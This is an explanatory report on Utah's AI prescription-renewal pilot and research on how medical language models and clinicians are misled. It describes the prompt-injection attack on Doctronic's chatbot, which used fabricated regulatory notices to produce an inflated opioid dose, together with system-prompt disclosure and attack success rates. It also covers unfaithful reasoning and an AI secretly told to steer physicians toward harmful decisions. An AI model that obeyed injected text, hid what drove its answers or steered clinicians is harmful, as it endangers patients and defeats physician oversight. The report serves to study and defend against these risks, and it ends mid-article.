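1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside company.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
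3. The system queries Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician.
4. The AI asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent laboratory tests.
5. The AI either approves the renewal or refers the case to a physician.

The AI may renew only about 190 listed drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. The list includes drugs for common conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, and excludes controlled substances such as opioids. The AI may not start or change a treatment. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician, and pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI.

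Physicians check the AI's decisions in three phases. They review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it has gone. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Medical Economics (2026) reports a stricter version, in which each class of drug needs its own 250 advance reviews. The agreement lists drugs in about nine categories. If those are the classes, physicians would check more than 2,000 decisions in advance instead of 250.

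The security terms require Doctronic to encrypt patients' data, keep its test systems apart from its live ones and check that nobody has altered its software or information. They mainly concern leaks and don't mention prompt injection, which works without a stolen password or altered software. A separate part of the agreement provides for automated monitoring, including a language model that reviews every conversation for departures from medical guidelines.

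Doctronic must also tell patients that they are dealing with generative AI, how their data will be used and how to complain to the state. It promised to log every decision point so that reviewers could trace the AI's clinical reasoning. But such a log records only the reasons the model gave, which may not reflect how it reached its decisions.

Before the launch there was little evidence of how well the system worked. Doctronic's application cited a study, co-written by its founders, of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The patients had new complaints, and nobody was trying to deceive the AI. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of an article in *JAMA Health Forum*, described the evidence as limited and noted that nobody planned an independent evaluation.

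### What Mindgard found

Mindgard, a London company, tested Doctronic's public chatbot in January and published its findings in March. After the researchers gave it fabricated regulatory updates, the chatbot stated the standard dose of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, as 30 milligrams every 12 hours, which Axios describes as triple the typical level for most adults. It also accepted a false report that COVID-19 vaccines had been suspended.

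MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* reports that the researchers first got the chatbot to disclose part of its hidden instructions, from which they learned about its safeguards. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said the weakness was common to language models in general. A model receives its developer's instructions and the user's messages as one stream of text, and nothing in its design reliably separates them. It also cannot determine from its training whether a recent notice is genuine.

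Most of the changes lasted for only one conversation. But SC Media reports that the false dose could also enter a SOAP note, a clinical record in a standard format, which the system could pass to a human clinician for approval. The clinician, who is supposed to catch the AI's mistakes, would then see the false dose in an ordinary-looking medical record.

Mindgard reported the problem to Doctronic's support team on 23 January and received an automated message on 25 January that the issue was resolved. Mindgard wrote again on 27 January to warn that the flaws remained and that it planned to publish. Doctronic closed the ticket again on 29 January.

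Mindgard sells security testing for AI, so an alarming result is good for its business. It also published a demonstration without a success rate, so its findings don't show how often such attempts fail. But Doctronic did not dispute that the chatbot had produced the text. Its co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, called this a known property of language models. The two companies disagreed about whether it mattered to patients in Utah.

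### Whether the finding applies to the pilot

Doctronic and the state replied that Mindgard had tested the public chatbot, not the system that renews prescriptions in Utah. According to Pavelle, the Utah system takes medications from the patient's records, can renew only existing prescriptions, and checks doses against outside clinical databases. Opioids are excluded regardless of what appears in a conversation or note. Outside Utah, a licensed physician reviews every prescription before authorising it.

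This is a good answer for the opioid example, because ordinary software can check a drug's name against a list and refuse anything that isn't on it, and nothing typed into the chat window can change the list. Pavelle compared the chatbot's statement about OxyContin to a chatbot agreeing that red is green. He also doubted that anyone would go to much trouble to get extra statins, the cholesterol drugs more typical of the list.

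The reply is weaker for decisions that depend on judgement. The list and the dose check can't determine whether a patient should still be taking a permitted drug at the permitted dose. The AI bases that decision partly on the conversation, where a false notice might influence it. For example, if a fake safety update listed a certain blood thinner as safe to take with ibuprofen, the AI might approve a renewal that it should have sent to a physician, even though the drug and dose were both correct. Pavelle says the system also checks drug interactions against a commercial database, which should catch this particular error if the patient mentions the ibuprofen.

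Nobody outside Doctronic has published a test of the Utah system that would settle the matter. Garraghan told MedCity News that Mindgard could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed. In a status update about three months after the launch, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users". Typical users don't forge regulatory notices, so the conclusion doesn't establish what would happen if someone did.

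A patient who deceives the AI mostly endangers themselves, and could deceive a doctor in the same way. The danger is greater when the false text comes from someone else. A patient might paste in false advice from a website, or an attacker might alter a document that the AI looks up for many patients. Mindgard didn't demonstrate either scenario on Doctronic's system.

### A recommendation with a false source

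The false opioid dose was attributed to a regulatory update. Suppose the clinical note reads, "Increase to 30 mg every 12 hours, in line with the revised national dosing guidance." A physician can see the basis for the recommendation and could look up the guidance. Giving advice that can be reviewed this way helps software qualify for the FDA's exemption.

But the review works only if the physician looks for the cited guidance and either finds it or fails to find it and becomes suspicious. A physician who only reads the note sees that the advice cites a source and may trust it more than advice without one, which would make the attack more effective. Looking up the sources would also take two hours for a physician with 40 notes to approve, if each note takes three minutes.

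A specialist might know from memory that the opioid dose is wrong. A plausible error is more dangerous. If a false guideline recommended a blood test every 12 months and the real one recommended every three, the physician would have to know the correct interval or open the real guideline to catch the error. An experiment with 225 physicians tested how often they notice when an AI argues for a harmful decision.

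### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked in a letter for the pilot to be suspended immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They objected more to the idea that renewals are routine than to manipulation. A physician who renews a prescription may adjust the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without such a review could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

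The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that the pilot was still in its first phase, so a licensed physician approved every renewal before the pharmacy received it. It also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the office could cancel the pilot if it proved unsafe. The argument about physician approval applies only to the first phase, which the pilot is meant to move past. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

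The board's concern and Mindgard's are both about what information the AI has. An honest patient who has forgotten a recent kidney test can mislead the AI as much as a dishonest one. In August, Jaiswal and colleagues noted in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that public materials did not show that the system had access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes their conclusion: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

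### The state's May memorandum

On 6 May the state considered whether to make Doctronic obtain each patient's health record from their regular doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) concedes that these records contain much that Surescripts lacks, including laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and a doctor's reasons for stopping a drug. It adds that this information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats.

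The office nevertheless recommended that Doctronic encourage, rather than require, patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline. It argued that a strict requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since by one estimate 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also argued that current refill decisions are no better informed. Pharmacists in most states can already give emergency refills from dispensing records alone, and a covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little individual review.

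These comparisons have some force, but an emergency refill in Utah covers at most 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. The pharmacist may also know the patient. The memorandum itself calls the comparison an incomplete defence of the pilot.

The office's reasoning about the drug list is less convincing. It argued that records would improve safety only modestly because the list already excluded drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. Yet later in the same document, it proposed requiring current laboratory values before the AI renews three drugs that prevent blood clots (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel), and a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list.

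For the three clot-preventing drugs, the office wanted the AI to ask about unusual bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned operations. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. This rule is harder to get around by persuasion than a model's overall judgement, provided that ordinary software applies it. But it still relies on the patient to answer truthfully.

The memorandum also dealt with responsibility for errors, which matters because a company that expects to pay for harm has more reason to guard against manipulation. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company could not be held liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals made under the pilot. According to Nonalgorithmic, an article by Jaiswal and colleagues, published almost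 four months later, still described terms that capped damages and required individual arbitration.

### Results and present status

Doctronic's results for the first five months, which the state published in May, come from its own physicians. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

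Doctronic has publicly cited 97% agreement with human doctors. But the first doctor accepted 91 of every 100 renewals the AI recommended, and the second doctor accepted about six of the other nine. The 91% figure is plainer, because only disputed cases went to a second doctor, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it.

The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient gave a false answer, or the AI recorded a true one wrongly, the physician could agree with a bad decision. High agreement therefore shows that the AI draws much the same conclusions as physicians would from the same notes, but it is little evidence that the notes are right.

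The physicians thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew a prescription. Doctronic's other chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could adjust the system to approve more renewals. This would help patients who need their medicine but reduce the caution that protects against false information.

Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that in July the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. Nonalgorithmic relays later figures that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. This is far below the 72% approval rate from the early months, so the two rates are probably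 calculated differently, such as one from all requests and the other from only those that reached a decision.

In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, there were safety concerns and both reviewers disagreed with the AI. Doctronic reports no adverse events. The state is now having ten volunteer clinicians review Doctronic's results, which is more independent than a review by the company's employees but is not a formal audit.

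The original 12 months ended in late October 2026. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year, and Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open in mid-November, so the state has presumably extended it. Utah has meanwhile gone further with another company, Nolla Health, whose AI may write first prescriptions for acne under physician oversight (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A first prescription has no earlier one to compare it with, so that pilot lacks one of the strongest checks in Doctronic's.

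### Controlled tests of prompt injection

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025), published in *JAMA Network Open*, measures how common the weakness is, which a demonstration on one chatbot can't show. The researchers ran 216 simulated conversations between a patient and one of three small commercial models. They inserted text designed to make the model recommend something harmful into half of the conversations and used the other half as a comparison. The 12 scenarios ranged from unproven supplements to opioids and drugs that cause birth defects.

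| Model | Conversations in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 |

The attacks succeeded in 94% of conversations. In the most dangerous scenarios, where the inserted text included fabricated evidence, they succeeded in 33 of 36. The harmful advice in these scenarios included recommending thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. In 69% of the attacked conversations, the harmful advice persisted when the patient asked further questions.

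Mindgard's researchers played a user who deceives the chatbot, whereas the patient in this study is the victim. The study showed that someone could insert the text between the patient's device and the model. The patient would type an honest question and see only the answer.

Larger and newer models did not do clearly better. In one pregnancy scenario, the attack worked in five of five attempts on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so few attempts, five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate of around 50%. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released stronger models since then, so these figures don't describe the systems patients use now.

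### How false evidence gains from its format

Omar and colleagues (2026), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, tested false evidence without any instructions. They gave 20 language models false medical claims and recorded whether the models accepted them. Some claims were health myths from Reddit. For others, the researchers took real hospital discharge notes and added a single false recommendation, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus.

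The models accepted 46% of the false claims in discharge notes but only 9% of those in forum posts. This may be because models treat clinical language as a sign of reliability, as people do. But the two groups also contained different claims. The forum posts repeated popular myths, which have been debunked many times in the text that models learn from, whereas the false lines in the discharge notes were newly invented. Testing the same claims in both formats would help separate the two explanations.

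An appeal to authority, such as a senior doctor's supposed endorsement, raised the models' acceptance of false claims from about 32% to 35% across all the material. Most other rhetorical tricks lowered acceptance or made no difference, perhaps because models have learned to associate them with bad arguments. OpenAI's GPT models were among the most resistant, while one small open model accepted more than 60% of the claims.

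The discharge-note result is more worrying for the Utah system. An AI that reads a patient's full record would see the kidney test the patient forgot, as the medical board wanted. It would also read any errors and forgeries in the record, in the format most likely to mislead models. Access to records probably still helps on balance, because missing information is common and forged notes are rare.

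Most of these tests score only the model's answer. The benchmark MISP-Bench scores the answer and the rationale separately, which matters because either can be wrong without the other. A model might ignore a false guideline when choosing a drug but repeat it in the explanation, and the doctor might then apply it to the next patient. Or the model might follow the guideline but give other reasons for its choice, so the doctor can't tell where the error came from.

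### Whether written rationales show what drove the answer

When the chatbot cited a fake notice to justify its opioid dose, its explanation was probably faithful, since the notice had changed its answer. Such an explanation helps anyone who checks it find the forgery. The error would be harder to catch if a model adopted the false dose but attributed it to the patient's severe pain.

Models sometimes leave out what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The questions were not specifically medical, and both models are now old.

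Matton and colleagues (2025) tested language models on medical questions in *Walk the Talk? Measuring the Faithfulness of LLM Explanations*. They changed one fact about the patient at a time, such as a symptom or a test result, and measured how much each change affected the model's answer. They compared the facts that affected the answer with those the model's explanation presented as important. Some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer.

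Suppose a model recommends stopping a drug and cites the patient's dizziness. If removing the dizziness from the record doesn't change the recommendation, but removing a fake safety notice does, the notice drove the answer. A hospital could run this test without access to the model's parameters. But the test takes at least one extra query for each fact, and it can mislead when either of two facts is enough to produce the same answer, because removing only one changes nothing.

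An unfaithful rationale does little harm if the doctor can confirm the recommendation in a real guideline. Faithfulness matters most when the doctor cannot check the medical argument independently, or when an investigator wants to find out where a false statement came from.

### Defences for language models

The simplest defence is to tell the model to be careful. In a 2025 study in *Communications Medicine*, Omar and colleagues put one invented detail, such as a fictitious disease or test, into each of 300 short patient cases. The six models they tested repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 66% of responses on average. Adding a one-paragraph warning that the case might contain inaccurate information lowered this to 44%, which is a worthwhile improvement but still high enough that the system needs other protection.

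Developers can also mark which text is data, so that the model is less likely to obey it. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines and colleagues (2024) altered the text of outside documents throughout so that the model could recognise it. This cut the success rate of attacks on GPT models from more than 50% to below 2%, but those attacks had not been designed to defeat the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar threats. They broke all 12, most of them more than 90% of the time. Defences for medical images have also failed against attacks designed to defeat them.

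Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could be misled by false evidence. A forged guideline can state a wrong dose without containing any instruction to the AI, and the model is supposed to use guidelines when it gives advice.

Source verification addresses this more directly. The system can look for a notice on the regulator's own site or in a library that the developer controls, rather than accepting it from the conversation. If it finds nothing, it can disregard the claim or send the case to a physician. This would have stopped the fabricated updates that Mindgard used. It fails if someone has altered the library, and it can delay the use of a genuine warning that nobody has added yet. The system must also check that the source supports the advice, since it's possible to cite a real guideline for a dose that the guideline doesn't include.

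Doctronic also uses a second AI, which it calls a guardian, to monitor conversations for risky behaviour. It may catch what the first model missed, but if it reads the same conversation, the same false notice may mislead it too. The guardian would be more independent if it received only the proposed prescription and the patient's verified record.

Hard limits outside the model are the most dependable defence against the errors they cover. A separate program can reject any drug that isn't on the list, any dose that differs from the last prescription and any renewal for a patient who is overdue for a visit. The program doesn't interpret language, so arguments can't change its decisions. Its rules are few, so developers can test it completely.

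Such limits have to use information that the attacker doesn't control. Metformin, a diabetes drug on Utah's list, can become unsafe when a patient's kidneys fail. A renewal might match the dose on the old prescription, so a dose limit would let it through. A rule that requires a recent kidney test would stop it, but only if the result comes from the laboratory. If the system accepts the patient's account of the result, a false answer would get past the rule as easily as it would get past the model.

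## Can physicians detect an AI that argues for a harmful decision? The 225-physician experiment

Fixed rules can block a drug that isn't on an approved list, but they can't determine whether a diagnosis fits a patient. When a language model advises on such questions, a physician is often the last check. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) tested this check by secretly instructing an AI to steer physicians towards harmful decisions. The physicians chose a harmful option about half the time, and almost none suspected manipulation.

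### One model with two sets of instructions

The 225 physicians came from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines. All had expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of conditions such as severe strokes and head injuries. With help from an AI, they made a series of decisions about diagnosis and treatment in anonymised cases.

Each physician used the same model under two conditions, without knowing that its instructions differed. The researchers told the model to steer the physician towards correct options in one condition and harmful options in the other. Experts had agreed which options were correct and which were harmful.

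| | AI steering towards correct options | AI steering towards harmful options |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Other decisions | 15% | 26% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

The figures cover 2,485 decisions, or about 11 per physician. After statistical adjustment, the harmful instructions raised the rate of harmful decisions by 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 43 to 51). More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected.

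Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the adversarial AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. The other 49 reported something unusual, but they may have noticed it too late or thought it unimportant. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering or manipulation. Unlike the radiologists who looked for altered mammograms, these physicians had no warning that anyone might be deceiving them.

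A physician who thinks the AI has made an ordinary mistake may reject one suggestion and keep using the system, but one who suspects manipulation is more likely to stop using it and report it. If physicians in a hospital were as unsuspecting as those in the experiment, a compromised system with 100 users would lead to about one such report.

### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment assumes an attack has already succeeded. Prompt injection or a dishonest vendor could compromise a real system in the same way, but the results don't show how likely that is.

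The results also don't show how the physicians would have done without AI, because the experiment compared two AIs that steered them in opposite directions. If the physicians would have got 60% of the decisions right alone, for example, the harmful AI lowered their accuracy by 35 percentage points and the helpful one raised it by 23.

The decisions within a case may also have depended on one another. A physician who accepted a false diagnosis might then have chosen treatments to suit it, so one deception could have produced several harmful decisions. Harmful decisions do seem to have clustered somewhat. If half of the decisions fell under each condition, each physician made five or six with the harmful AI. If each of those had independently had a 49% chance of being harmful, about 98% of physicians would have made at least one harmful decision, but only 84% did. Differences between physicians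 could also explain this clustering.

An anonymised case leaves out some of the safeguards of a real hospital. A nurse or pharmacist might question a dangerous order, and the physician might see the patient getting worse. But a physician on a busy ward has other patients waiting and may check the AI's advice less carefully.

The model was also trying to mislead physicians, so the 49% figure is weak evidence of how often they follow an AI's unintentional errors.

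Finally, the model gave its recommendations and arguments together, so separating their effects would require a third condition with the same harmful recommendations but no arguments.

An earlier experiment shows how much a recommendation alone can influence physicians. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had made it up. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

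| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In the mammogram study, accuracy fell by 37 to 60 points when the suggested rating was wrong, although nobody argued for it. Accuracy fell by 58 points in the neurocritical care experiment, where the AI did argue. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the AI's arguments may not have been the main reason physicians followed it. Experience helped in the mammogram study, yet even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

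### Heat maps that exposed a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians reject bad advice by showing the same advice with and without explanations. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read case descriptions with chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused it.

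The clinicians first assessed two cases without AI. They then saw six with AI predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that rated pneumonia as very likely in patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density, so a clinician could in principle see that the model was not basing its prediction on the lungs.

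Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how far each kind of help changed this, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the maps may have helped more than the average suggests, but much of the loss clearly remained.

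This is a problem for the hope that faithful explanations will expose bad outputs. These heat maps showed that the model was relying on the wrong thing, and clinicians still followed it. Jabbour points out that clinicians have to understand an explanation before it can help them. A highlighted collarbone might mean that the model has gone wrong, but a clinician might take it for a harmless quirk of the display.

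Heat maps may also add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The further gain from the map was not statistically significant. SmoothGrad gave the most stable maps for convolutional networks in tests by Repetto and colleagues, so even a relatively stable explanation may not improve decisions.

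### Written reasons compared with heat maps

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heat maps with written explanations. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays: 20 with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, and the participant said whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The AI was right 70% of the time.

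Across all the films, the type of explanation made no significant difference. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with only written reasons than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They still liked the written explanations best. They also estimated that the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with written reasons, although the same model made all the predictions.

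Wrong advice was most persuasive when it came with a largely correct written explanation. Participants were then 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. Three radiologists had rated the explanations for how much correct information they contained, not for faithfulness.

An attacker would want this combination, which resembles the ambiguous explanations that Vadillo and colleagues described. A doctor who checked the film would find a real shadow at the location given in the explanation, and might become more confident in the false diagnosis.

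Showing both kinds of explanation worked best when good explanations accompanied right advice and poor ones accompanied wrong advice. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. When the pairing was reversed, accuracy was 3.9 points lower, though this fell just short of statistical significance. An unintentional error will often come with a poor explanation that helps physicians notice it, but an attacker can try to supply a good explanation for wrong advice.

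These effects are small compared with those in the neurocritical care experiment. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they saw written reasons and an average of 63.8% of the time when they didn't. But unlike a chatbot, a fixed explanation can't answer a doctor's objections, so the comparison probably understates how persuasive a conversation could be.

### Advice before or after the physician's own diagnosis

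If seeing the AI's answer first misleads doctors, they could make their own diagnosis before looking at it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this order with 153 primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. The Columbia University-led team published the final version in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

Each physician diagnosed 12 skin conditions from photographs. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. It gave either a prediction with a confidence level or the same prediction with a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation from a language model. Some physicians made a diagnosis first and revised it after seeing the AI's advice. The others saw the advice first, then reconsidered with the advice hidden.

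Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* calls their expertise a firewall. However, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much.

The study's 623 members of the public had an easier task, telling melanomas from harmless moles, and were 69.7% accurate without AI. Wrong advice with a written explanation lowered their accuracy by 21.1 percentage points, compared with 14.6 for a wrong prediction alone. Because they started with higher accuracy than the physicians as well as less expertise, comparing the two groups' drops doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. Better evidence that expertise is protective comes from 320 medical students, who did the same task as the physicians and deferred to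 the AI more often.

The order of advice seemed to matter most with written explanations. Seeing these first raised the share of "deferential" physicians by 19 percentage points. But each of the study's eight combinations of explanation and order had about 19 physicians, so that difference amounts to roughly four people.

The measure of deference is also crude. Xu and colleagues counted physicians as deferential if they were correct only on cases where the AI was right, so a physician who rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis but chose a different wrong one would still count. Physicians who saw the AI's advice first were in the end about as accurate as those who diagnosed first.

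Other trials have not shown a clear benefit from diagnosing first either. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) reviews two. In a trial by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft, 70 physicians scored 85% on diagnostic reasoning when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, but the difference was not significant. In the other, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable. Recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy.

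Some evidence even supports the opposite order. Spitzer and colleagues, whose own trial is described below, cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy when physicians received them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect afterwards. Physicians who have committed to a diagnosis may therefore resist good advice as well as bad.

Many researchers still recommend that physicians make a diagnosis before consulting the AI. Bihorac reports that Brode recommends this in *JAMA Internal Medicine* and asks developers to build the step into their software. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, relays a similar suggestion from the *Nature Medicine* study. Diagnosing first is a sensible precaution against a manipulated system, but nobody has shown that it works against one. The trials mostly measured overall accuracy with AIs that were usually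 right, and a safeguard against rare attacks might not improve overall accuracy.

Diagnosing first can also backfire if the physician tells the AI the diagnosis. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges from the Stanford trial, the AI listed all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, but in only 3% when it went first. A physician who types in a diagnosis and asks for a second opinion may therefore get the same diagnosis back. Bihorac suggests that hospitals have the physician and the AI each record an impression before either sees the other's.

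A recorded first diagnosis would also show when the AI had changed the physician's mind. Xu and colleagues suggest that a large change could automatically trigger a second human opinion. In the neurocritical care experiment, this might have caught physicians switching from a correct option to a harmful one. But when the AI is good, most changes are likely to be improvements. In the skin study, AI advice nearly tripled the physicians' accuracy, so most second opinions would only confirm that the AI was right.

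### Physicians trained to evaluate AI

A seemingly simpler remedy is to train physicians. Bihorac describes a trial in Lahore, Pakistan, in which Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers. Each physician then worked through six written cases and could consult an AI. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the AI's suggestions.

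One case described a woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the nerves and muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which is fatal, and cited an electrical test of her muscles that was not in the case notes. A physician could have caught this error just by checking the notes.

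The physicians given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those given accurate advice. If these averages cover all six cases and the flawed suggestions caused the entire difference, scores on the three affected cases were about 23 points lower.

The trial shows that trained physicians can still be misled. It doesn't show that training is useless, because everyone took the course and untrained physicians might have done worse. The trial was also small, and its comparison group received accurate advice rather than no advice.

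Software could instead be designed to make people reason for themselves. Bihorac cites a trial that analysed 389 fourth-year medical students in China. Some could ask an AI for answers, while others used one that only asked them to explain their reasoning. A week after losing access, 24.6% of those who had started with the questioning AI solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could get answers from the start and 9% of those who had no AI. The test was a single case, and it measured learning rather than resistance to bad advice. But a doctor who can solve a case alone is better able to notice an AI's mistakes.

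### Where explanations helped

The best evidence for written explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw advice from GPT-4, which gave either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

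Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the AI's errors. Their figures for how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI only partly support this:

| AI's diagnosis and explanation | Plain diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
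|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When the AI was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did far better than those who saw the list of five. But they followed wrong advice almost exactly as often as those who saw the plain diagnosis. The step-by-step group benefited mainly by accepting more correct advice, including when the reasoning behind it was wrong.

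The AI was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80%) than when it gave a plain diagnosis (75%). When the researchers looked only at cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. This comparison left out many of the cases where AI advice could make the most difference, so it doesn't rule out a benefit.

Still, when the AI and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw the plain diagnosis or the step-by-step reasoning gave a different answer about 70% of the time, which is encouraging. Specialists can evidently reject many of an AI's unintentional errors in their own field, but that rate may not hold against an AI that is trying to persuade them.

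Explanations have also helped dermatologists on average. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with plain AI predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations, with melanomas and harmless moles weighted equally. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The higher average doesn't show whether they rejected more wrong advice or accepted more right advice.

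In the skin study, written explanations helped physicians judge when they were likely to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with these explanations and 0.08 without AI. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that accuracy rose by 17.7 points with written explanations and 25.8 points with the prediction alone, but the difference was not significant. Better judgment of their own accuracy could still protect patients if it leads uncertain doctors to ask a colleague.

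### Whether the law can rely on a physician's review

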